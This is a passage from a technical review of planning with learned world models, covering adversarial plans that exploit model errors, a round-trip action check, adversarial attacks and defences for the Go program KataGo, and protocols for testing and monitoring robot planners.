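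Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 1.0 and a good plan 1.5. The bad plan's actions add up to 10, but the network infers 6 from the predicted states, so the squared mismatch is 16. The good plan's actions add up to 5 and the network infers 4.8, so its squared mismatch is 0.04. If $r$ is multiplied by 0.1, the new costs are 2.6 and about 1.5, and the planner now prefers the good plan.

On Wall, the check raised success from 39% to 76% without correcting the labels or retraining the world model. The small network took 4.5 to 15 minutes to train and added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. The table compares each planner's adversarial rate with the effect of the check on its final plan, without replanning.

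| World model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
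| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, two rooms | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, two rooms | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check improved all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them by more than chance would explain. It raised success for one of the other six planners and lowered it for five, by as much as 15 points. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a planner's adversarial rate first and not using the check if the rate is low.

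The method is weakest when the sum of a block's actions doesn't determine where the movement ends, as the small gain on Reacher shows. The sum is enough for a point that moves a set distance per action, but the motors of a jointed arm apply forces, and the effect of a force depends on when it acts and how fast the arm is already moving.

The check also can't detect an error that leaves the actions and predicted states consistent. If the model wrongly predicts that a push to the right moves a heavy block, the network may correctly infer a push to the right from the predicted states. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026), which studies models that generate future images and actions together, measures consistency by executing the actions and comparing the predicted images with the real ones. That comparison would reveal the error about the block, but only after the robot has acted.

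### ACID and the choice of target

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) introduced the idea of inferring actions back from predicted transitions during planning. It adds the difference between each planned action and the inferred one to the planning cost, with a weight that adapts to the scale of the costs. In tests with four world models on six tasks, including handling rigid and soft objects and navigating by camera, the method improved planning throughout and could match the ordinary planner's accuracy with much less computation.

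Tian and colleagues compared the two targets using the same small network. Without replanning, checking individual actions, as ACID does, raised success to 64% on Wall, 71% with the cube and 78% in the two rooms, while checking sums raised it to 76%, 79% and 81%. With replanning, checking individual actions lowered success on Wall from 88% to 76%, while checking sums left it about the same at 89%.

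This comparison tests ACID's target rather than the full method, because ACID uses a different kind of inverse-dynamics network. The difference between the two checks should disappear if the world model predicts a state after every action, because they then compare the same thing.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the optimiser's curse with Bayesian statistics, which combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. With normal distributions, the corrected value is

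$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(\hat v - m),$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimate, $m$ is the value one would expect of a typical plan, and $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true values and the errors. Suppose $m$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 1. A familiar plan with an estimate of 2 and an error of 0.5 has a corrected value of 1.6. An unfamiliar plan with an estimate of 3 and an error of 2 has a corrected value of only 0.6, so the familiar plan wins.

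If $\sigma$ is the same for every plan, the correction makes the predictions more accurate but doesn't change which plan ranks first. It can improve the choice only when the planner has information about which estimates are less reliable. Ben-Haim raises the related objection that the method needs probability distributions the decision-maker may have no way of knowing.

A practical way to estimate $\sigma$ is to train several world models separately, as an *ensemble*, and penalise plans on which their predictions disagree. For Wall, Tian and colleagues added four predictors to the original, which raised CEM's success from 39% to 61%, compared with 76% with the round-trip check. Training four predictors also takes far longer than training one small network, and evaluating every candidate with all five takes five times as many model calls.

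An ensemble can miss errors that its members share. Suppose five models predict that a point will move by 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 centimetres. Their standard deviation is only 0.06 centimetres, but if faulty labels taught all five to predict half the true distance, the point will actually move about 4 centimetres and each prediction will be off by about 2. All five predictors on Wall learned from the same labels, which may be why the ensemble helped less than the check.

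A penalty also needs the right weight, as Spieler and Behnke's results with MPPI show. Tian and colleagues reduced the risk of a wrong weight by rescaling the penalty in every round, as they did for the round-trip check.

### Stopping early and replanning

Stopping the search early is the remedy that takes the least computation. When Tian and colleagues used a separate set of problems to choose the number of rounds, success rose from 39% to 56% on the Wall task and from 64% to 68% on the cube task, and stayed at 77% on the two-room task. But a short search fails on some problems that need more rounds. With the round-trip check, CEM could run all 30 rounds and did better on all three tasks.

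Replanning lets the robot try again after a bad plan. It raised CEM's success rate from 64% to 70% with the cube and from 77% to 85% in the two rooms. The gain on Wall was much larger, from 39% to 88%, but the replanned version there also stopped each search after 10 rounds. Replanning with the check reached 81% with the cube and 87% in the two rooms.

Replanning works only when the agent can still recover, as a point can after stopping on the wrong side of a wall. An arm that has dropped the cube out of reach can't try again. On Wall, the check raised the success rate of the first plan alone from 54% to 66%, which would matter on a task that allows only one attempt.

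Other remedies change the training or limit which candidates the search considers. Adversarial retraining smooths the model's errors, and a policy prior keeps the search close to familiar behaviour. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the world model to compare the recorded action with alternatives, so that the planning cost matches the real consequences more closely. This improved planning with LeWM and another world model that uses inverse dynamics to prevent collapse. Unlike the round-trip check, it requires changing the world model's training.

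### What the error bounds cover

Theory can limit how much a planner loses through an inaccurate model, but only on average and under strict conditions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, study models such as LeWM that predict the features of the next observation. They measure a plan by its *regret*, the difference between its probability of reaching the goal and that of the best possible plan. For a plan of $T$ steps, they prove that the average regret is at most

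$$2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{\max_a R(a)}.$$

$R(a)$ measures how poorly the model fits the transitions that follow action $a$, and $c$ is a constant that is larger when some starting states are rare in the data.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a plan twice as long needs a model with a quarter of the risk $R$ to keep the same guarantee. Regret never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. Since $c$ is at least 1, a five-step plan needs an $R$ below 0.01 for the bound to be informative, and an $R$ of 0.0001 or less to guarantee an average regret of at most 10%.

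The proof for several steps assumes that each action has exactly one possible outcome and that the planner finds the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, so it doesn't cover search errors. It also uses a particular training loss, with a term that keeps the features of different observations apart. Neither DINO-WM nor LeWM uses this loss. The bound is an average over starting states and goals, so the plan for any individual problem could still be adversarial.

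More training data and a suitable latent state can lower the risk that a plan succeeds only inside the model. Cui and colleagues show that a longer latent vector can represent the transitions more accurately but needs more data to learn them, so neither the shortest nor the longest vector is best in general.

The maximum over actions is the hardest quantity to obtain in practice. It requires the model to be accurate for every action the planner might choose, in all the kinds of state that occur in the data. An ordinary validation loss covers only the recorded actions, and it can't detect mistakes in the recordings themselves.

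## Weaknesses that remain in superhuman Go programs

Go programs built like AlphaZero use the real rules when they search, so errors in predicting the next position can't explain their failures. If such a program loses a game it should have won, the fault lies in its policy and value networks or in the search they guide.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, which learns by self-play and was the strongest open-source Go program at the time. They estimate that it plays better than any human when it runs more than 128 simulations per move. They trained an attacker that beats KataGo almost every time but loses to human amateurs.

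### How the attacker learned

The attacker began as a small network with random weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's. When simulating KataGo's turns, the attacker's modified tree search drew moves from KataGo's policy network, so it planned against KataGo's likely replies instead of the best possible ones. This requires being able to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to its weights.

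An attacker that loses every game learns little, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough. Once the attacker could beat KataGo's final network playing without search, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attacker trained in this way won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but it couldn't beat KataGo with 32 or more simulations. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a second attacker. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table gives the second attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

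| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helps KataGo, although the difference between the last two rows could be chance. But KataGo still lost most of its games with ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

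### The ring

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The attacker started the small group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that even someone who had played for a few months might find. In most games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and often drops only one move before the capture.

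The ring shape seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones so that the ring was broken but the best move and the likely winner stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position completely differently. Even KataGo's wins are weak evidence that it recognises the danger. In all ten of the losses they examined, the attacker had built a ring or something close to one, and in four the attacker missed a chance to capture.

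### Why search can miss the danger

Suppose KataGo plays Black and White has nearly surrounded a ring of Black's stones. Black can either save the ring now by capturing the White stones inside it or take territory elsewhere. If Black takes the territory, White can capture the ring with four more moves, whatever Black does. The value network treats the ring as safe and gives Black a 99% chance of winning in every position before the capture.

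To find the danger, the search has to try all four of White's moves in order. Each looks pointless if the ring is safe, so suppose the policy gives each a prior of 5%. As long as the values are equal, visits follow the priors. White's first move then gets one visit in 20, the first two in sequence get one in 400, and all four get one in 160,000. A search with 4,096 simulations will almost certainly not reach the capture. If the value network detected the danger two White moves earlier, one simulation in 400 would reveal it. If White needed a fifth move, the figure would be one in 3.2 million.

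The first simulation that reaches the capture changes little, because the search averages its result with thousands of estimates of 99%. Averaging can't cancel the error here, because every estimate contains it. Black can also push the capture deeper into the tree by making threats that White must answer.

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs to find a correct move in ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 simulations. It preferred a correct move in two positions with 5,000 simulations, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. These positions came from games against an earlier attacker that had trained against at most 256 simulations. The final attacker set longer traps, with an average of 8.4 moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself, compared with 6.4 for the earlier attacker. In five positions from games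 that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

### Other programs and human attackers

The attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never trained against either, and its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

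People can use the method more flexibly. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have since beaten several more programs with the same kind of attack.

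### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defended program.

The first defence adds examples of the attack to the training data. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training produced attackers that won with slightly different rings. Wu added positions from two of the new attacks in February 2024. By May, one attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that builds larger rings.

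One of the two attacks that Wu's update stopped, the "gift attack", does not use a ring. KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attack works within a small, fixed number of moves, so a larger search can find the problem, and the attack's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 simulations. A ring can take almost any number of moves to capture, so the danger is much harder to detect by searching further.

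In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the earlier attackers nearly every time, provided it used some search, but the final version was still vulnerable to new ones. A human would defend against all of these attackers' rings in the same way, so KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule.

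The third defence uses a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble recognising that a large group forms a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely on its own games, and with enough search it reached the level of top professionals, but it had the same weakness. In one position that Black was winning, 512 simulations gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 simulations, the network also evaluated the original position correctly.

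The table gives the new attackers' win rates by the number of simulations the defended program used per move. The attackers always used 600. A dash means that Tseng and colleagues give no exact figure.

| Defended program | Attack | 512 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
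| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, since the original attacker had won 72% of games even when KataGo used ten million simulations. But the attackers in the table that beat KataGo needed only 5% to 26% as much training computation as their targets. More search lowered their win rates, though only slowly for the strongest. KataGo needed more search to beat those attackers than to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 simulations, even though the copy is a far better player by any ordinary measure.

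A hybrid of the two network types may do somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests one against the original attacker, and Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

People can also carry out some of the newer attacks. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of both studies, needed three attempts to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations using a large ring. The narrower ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 simulations, and he managed the gift attack only when KataGo did not search. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat, even with 65,536 simulations.

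### The situation in 2026

The win rates in the table may not apply to current versions of KataGo. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they didn't test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that month.

In August 2026, the former world number one Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even when the programs start with a nine-stone advantage. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His description resembles the ring attack, but it is only indirect evidence because he presented no test of a current program.

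A month earlier, the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won a three-game match against KataGo, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls this a first. The match provides little evidence about the blind spot. The newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he relied on ordinary strong play rather than trying to confuse the program. He used a long, complicated opening to leave less of the board open, then protected his lead to the end.

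### A blind spot shared by policy and search

Self-play can preserve an error like this. If neither side treats rings as vulnerable, neither attacks them, so the rings survive and the results seem to confirm the value network's estimate. The search then does not favour defending a ring, and the policy learns from the search to give the saving move a low prior in the next search. Comparing the policy's choice with the search's would not reveal the error, because both choose the same wrong move.

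Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since changing the network type didn't remove the weakness. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would remove it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while someone is trying to attack it.

Such positions apparently hardly ever occur unless someone creates them on purpose. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The weaknesses therefore matter very little in practice for a program that plays only ordinary opponents. A robot pushing a block also has no opponent looking for its weaknesses, but if it plans with a learned model, its own search can find the model's errors.

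More search also increases the computation needed to train an attacker. The separately trained attacker in the table needed slightly more than four times as much training to succeed against 1,024 simulations as against 256, and further training barely helped it against 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

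However, it is hard to predict how much extra search will protect a program, because that depends on which weakness the attacker finds. The last attacker in the series trained against opponents using at most 512 simulations, yet it won 42% of its games against those using 65,536.

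## Testing a planner before relying on it

A planner's success rate depends on its world model, its search, the tasks and the definition of success. Running the tests in the order below helps identify which of these explains a result.

| Test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execute the plans outside the model | Plans fail although the model predicts success | The search exploits errors in the model |
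| 2. Run the policy alone, a simple sampling planner and a robot that stands still | One of them does as well | The planner adds nothing, or the tasks are too easy |
| 3. Vary the search budget and plot true success | Success rises, or falls | The search was too short, or it is finding model errors |
| 4. Test with and without replanning | Only replanning succeeds | Single plans are unreliable, and the task allows a second try |
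| 5. Lengthen the horizon | Success falls | Prediction errors build up, or there are too many values to search |
| 6. Disturb the system | Success falls even with replanning | The model is wrong in a way that new observations don't correct |
| 7. Try goals unlike the training data | Success falls | The planner depends on recorded behaviour |
| 8. Time each decision | Some take longer than the robot can wait | The measured success rates don't apply to this robot |

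### Executing the plans

Success inside the world model doesn't reveal that model's errors, which limits both Psenka and colleagues' success rates for GRASP and the 100 trials of *WorldPlanner*. Results can change greatly when plans are executed. On 24 PushT tasks, Yin and colleagues compared CEM with a planner that executes its single best candidate, both holding each sampled action for five steps. CEM's median cost was predicted to be 0.075 and was 0.081 after execution, while the other planner's was predicted to be 0.132 and was 0.535. CEM solved 21 of the tasks and the other planner solved 6.

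A world model's predicted images can look good even when it plans badly, so inspecting them is no substitute for testing the planner. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, found a mistake in the training code of V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robot arms. The code trained the model to repeat a state it had already predicted instead of predicting the next one. The released model planned much worse than a corrected version, but its predicted images looked about as good. It even seemed to predict correctly that a cup rises with a closed gripper and stays put with an open one.

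The definition of success can also change which planner scores higher. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary CEM with a version that forced the pusher to end at its own goal position, using DINO-WM on 96 PushT episodes. When only the block had to reach its goal, ordinary CEM solved 79 episodes and the constrained version solved 75. When the pusher also had to be in place, ordinary CEM solved 62 and the constrained version still solved 75.

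### Comparing with something simpler

The simplest baseline for a planner is a robot that does nothing. Jia and colleagues tested two world models on 90 short tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. CEM solved 75 tasks with one model and 80 with the other, but a robot that stood still solved 69. Only nine of the tasks required moving the object more than a centimetre.

Policies and recorded actions are harder to beat. On the PushT episodes, a policy trained to copy recordings solved 41 of 96, while CEM solved 62, which justified its extra computation. On 168 tasks from Metaworld, where a simulated arm handles objects, planning did worse than averaging the 30 most suitable recorded action sequences, which requires no world model. Averaging solved 127 tasks, while using a world model to choose one of the same 30 sequences solved 84 or 87, depending on the model. However, averaging solved only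 13 tasks without being given the position where the hand should end up.

Changing one part of the system at a time also helps to show what causes failures. On the Wall task, Yin and colleagues removed 2 of 13 failures by replacing DINO-WM's predictor with the one from DDP-WM, a newer model. They removed 11 by keeping the old predictor and holding each sampled action for five steps. If another planner avoids a failure with the same model and budget, the model didn't make that failure unavoidable. By this reasoning, the search caused at least 55% of the failures across their nine combinations of model and task, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 38%.

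A quick score can help choose which models to test. *VIScore* rates a trained world model in about seven seconds without running the planner, and its ratings correlate with success rates at 0.90. But a high rating doesn't show that a particular planner will avoid the model's errors.

### Varying the search budget

Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many samples per round. On the 96 PushT episodes, the larger search solved 70 with either world model. That was eight more than before with DINO-WM, but only two more with JEPA-WM, the model from Terver and colleagues' study. On 112 Metaworld tasks, successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, which could be chance. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, so it would have looked clearly better on a plot of predicted cost.

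If more search doesn't help, the tester can look for the cause using a *known solution*, a recorded action sequence that reached the goal. The tester scores it with the planner's own cost and compares it with the candidates from the search. If the known solution has the lowest cost, the failure is a search error, because the planner would have chosen that solution if the search had found it. Otherwise, the planner is giving a bad plan a lower cost than one that works. The tester can then recompute the cost from images of the states that the plans actually reached. The error is in the model's predictions if this new cost ranks the plans correctly, and in the scoring if it doesn't.

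On PushT, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search errors. On Metaworld, none of the 67 failures with DINO-WM were search errors. When Jia and colleagues computed the cost from real final states, it ranked a random successful plan above a random failed one 94% of the time, but only 54% of the time when they computed it from predicted ones. That points to prediction errors, which a longer search can't fix.

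The adversarial rate gives similar information about a single search, since it counts problems for which the planner finds a solution and then loses it. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems.

### Replanning and longer horizons

A planner with a weak search can still score well if it is allowed to replan. Yin and colleagues measured success after each of three planning rounds on Wall and PointMaze, with 600 episodes per planner. Ordinary CEM succeeded in 70.2% of episodes after one round and 94.5% after three, while the version with held actions rose from 81.7% to 99%. Replanning helped much less on PushT, where three rounds raised ordinary CEM's success rate with DDP-WM only from 84.7% to 87.3% over 150 episodes. For a task that can't be retried, such as pouring a liquid, the success rate after one round is the relevant one.

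A planner that replans often may also score the wrong state. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that many planners score the state at the end of the horizon but replan before they reach it. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part of the plan instead repaired performance on PushT and the two-room task, so the model is not always the cause of a poor result with replanning.

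A test of longer horizons should begin with goals that a single plan can reach. The tester can then increase the goal distance and the planning horizon together, and measure the prediction error at each length. Metaworld's usual protocol for these models instead puts the goal 100 steps away, while the plans cover about 30, so no single plan can reach it.

Terver and colleagues give a bound for this error. Suppose the model is wrong by at most $\delta$ in one step from a real state, and each further step multiplies any existing error by at most $\Lambda$. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

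$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1}.$$

With $\delta$ = 1 and $\Lambda$ = 1.1, the limit is 6.1 after five steps and 98 after 25. With $\Lambda$ = 0.9, it is 4.1 after five steps and never exceeds 10. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore perform very differently in planning, and single-step validation loss won't show the difference.

### Disturbances, unfamiliar goals and time

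The tester should first apply disturbances one at a time, to see which one matters, and then together, as in Goh and colleagues' tests of Fast-TD-MPC. The disturbances should include lasting changes, such as a slippery table, as well as sudden kicks.

Many benchmarks take their goals from recorded runs. A stricter test uses goals that combine position and angle in new ways, lie behind an obstacle or are out of the camera's view at the start.

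Decision time runs from the camera image to the motor command, measured on the computer the robot will use. If the robot needs commands at fixed intervals, the slowest decisions matter more than the average, as with the gate in Fast-TD-MPC.

### How many trials are enough

A perfect score in a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a planner's true failure rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence solves

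$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For 50 trials this gives $p$ = 5.8%, so a planner that never failed in the test may still fail about once in 17 attempts. To claim a failure rate below 1%, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

which means 299 trials without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to 473 trials and two raise it to 628. The tester has to fix the number in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the confidence level meaningless.

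To have a good chance of passing, a planner also needs a true failure rate well below the claimed one. The chance of completing 299 trials without a failure is only 22% if the true failure rate is 0.5%, and 74% if it is 0.1%.

Comparing two planners also takes many trials. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 95% requires about 435 trials per planner. Giving both planners the same problems usually reduces this number, because only the problems that exactly one planner solves affect the comparison. If the same planner solves all of these, there must be at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.03 with six).

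These calculations assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the planner will be used. Jia and colleagues tested on 96 PushT episodes taken from only 21 recorded trajectories. These episodes contain less information than 96 unrelated ones, so the team treats each trajectory as one unit in its statistics.

### Design choices and planners in the JEPA-WM study

Terver and colleagues started from DINO-WM without *proprioception*, the robot's measurements of its own position, and changed one component at a time. They compared CEM with two gradient planners (plain gradient descent and Adam) and with a sampling planner from the software library Nevergrad. The ranking depended on the task:

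| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Metaworld | Adam was best, and plain gradient descent was competitive with CEM |
| Wall, PushT, PointMaze | CEM was clearly ahead of Nevergrad, and the gradient planners did very poorly |
| RoboCasa | CEM and Nevergrad were about level, and the gradient planners did reasonably well |
| Videos of a real arm | CEM and Nevergrad were about level, and the gradient planners did much worse |

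Terver and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the cost. Moving directly towards the goal works in the Metaworld tasks, whereas the cost in the other tasks has local minima. CEM was the best choice overall, but Nevergrad needed no tuning, which is useful on a new task.

Larger encoders and deeper predictors improved results on real recordings but not in simple simulations. Training on the model's own predictions worked best over two steps in simulation and over six on the real data. Proprioception helped consistently where the study could test it. Without it, the Metaworld arm got close to its target and then swung back and forth, because moving the last few centimetres hardly changed the image features.

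The table compares the model that combines the best choices with its two predecessors. The numbers in brackets are the reported spreads.

| Task | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC, corrected | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 81.6 (3.4) | – | 83.9 (2.3) |
| Wall | 64.1 (4.6) | – | 78.8 (3.9) |
| PushT | 66.0 (4.7) | – | 70.2 (2.8) |
| Metaworld, reaching | 44.8 (8.9) | – | 58.2 (9.3) |
| RoboCasa, reaching | 19.1 (13.4) | 16.2 (8.3) | 25.4 (16.6) |
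| RoboCasa, placing | 21.7 (7.2) | 33.1 (7.2) | 30.7 (8.0) |
| Videos of a real arm | 39.4 (2.1) | 42.9 (2.5) | 48.2 (1.8) |

The improvement is clear on Wall and on the videos, but not on RoboCasa, where the spreads are as large as the differences. The last row measures how closely the planned actions match those in 16 recorded videos. It isn't a success rate, because no arm executed the plans. A planner that finds a different but equally good way to grasp a cup would score lower. The study's recommendations for real manipulation therefore need a test on a physical robot.

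### V-JEPA 2-AC on physical arms

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports such a test for the original V-JEPA 2-AC. The researchers trained the model on about 62 hours of robot video, then used it to control Franka arms with one ordinary camera each in two laboratories that did not appear in the data. CEM drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds to plan a single action, and replanned after the robot executed it. For picking up and placing an object, the planner also received two images of intermediate stages.

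The researchers compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, and with planning through Cosmos, a video generation model. They ran 10 trials per task in each laboratory, but tested Cosmos only in the second.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
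| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 15% | 75% | – | 60% |
| Move a held box | 70% | 75% | – | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

The lead over Octo of 16 successes to 3 in 20 trials of picking and placing the cup is too large to be chance. The absolute rates are much less certain, since 16 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 56% to 94%. The mistake in the training code also affected these results, so a corrected model might do better.

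V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action. A pick-and-place run has 18 planning steps, so each run needs nearly five minutes of computation, and 299 runs would need about 24 hours. Cosmos took four minutes per action with a tenth as many samples, or more than an hour per run. Because the sample counts differed, the comparison shows which system works better in practice, but not which model predicts better when both are searched equally.

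The researchers had tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked well. To measure how the camera's position affected the model, they placed the camera at different angles around the table and recorded 200 random movements at each. They checked which action the model would have chosen to produce each movement. On movements of about 5 centimetres, the model was off by about 1.6 centimetres, mostly because it rotated their direction. The rotation changed almost in proportion to the camera's angle. A short calibration could measure and correct it, but the robot experiments didn't use one.

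Success at reaching also depends heavily on the test. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in every trial on the physical arms, while Terver and colleagues' corrected version succeeded in 16.2% of reaching trials in RoboCasa. In Jia and colleagues' RoboCasa tasks, most of which were also reaching tasks, it solved 80 of 90. The goals, cameras and criteria all differed, so none of these figures can be used to predict the others.

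### A navigation test from 2026

*InJePA* (2026) tests a planner on real-world navigation, using features from the later V-JEPA 2.1. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs, with 135 trials each. LWM is a baseline tested with two different sets of image features, and NoMaD is a navigation policy.

| System | Standard goals | Goals out of view | Goals needing a detour | All |
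|---|---|---|---|---|
| InJePA | 84.4% | 35.6% | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| LWM, CroCo features | 87.6% | 11.1% | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| LWM, V-JEPA features | 46.7% | 2.2% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| NoMaD | 30.7% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 25.7% |

The CroCo baseline would have come first if the test had used only standard goals. InJePA leads overall because it did better on the harder goals, especially those out of view. It still missed nearly two thirds of the out-of-view goals, so its overall success rate is a poor guide to how it would perform on a robot that often has to find places it can't see.

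### What a physical robot can't test

A simulator can return to exactly the same state as often as necessary, so testers can execute hundreds of candidates from one starting point, or execute the plan after every round of search. The simulator can also take the world model's place and give the planner exact predictions, which shows how much of the failure rate is due to the model. Testers can also run thousands of trials, including ones that would break a real arm.

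The adversarial rate is hard to measure on hardware because a person can put the block back only approximately, and each attempt changes the scene. Other tests still work well. The known-solution test needs only recordings of successful runs, since the tester can score both the recorded actions and the planner's candidates without moving the robot. Each executed plan also allows one comparison between the predicted and the observed state. It is sensible to use the simulator to find out why a planner fails and the robot to measure how often it fails.

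### Monitoring a planner in use

The most direct signal during use is the difference between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the camera image after the action. WorldPlanner uses a similar check and searches again when the view differs too much from the plan. A robot can also monitor whether it is still getting closer to the goal, how unfamiliar its current state is and how long each decision takes. For a model like V-JEPA 2-AC, comparing inferred movements with actual ones could reveal that someone has knocked the camera.

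The alarm threshold should be based on successful runs under normal conditions and account for the number of decisions per run. If 1% of normal steps exceed the threshold, a run of 18 independent decisions has a 17% chance of a false alarm. Requiring two alarms in a row would make false alarms rarer but delay the response by one action.

Only two of these signals, the decision time and the unfamiliarity of the starting state, are available before the robot moves. The others come too late to prevent the first bad action, so the robot also needs small steps, a limit on force and a safe way to stop.
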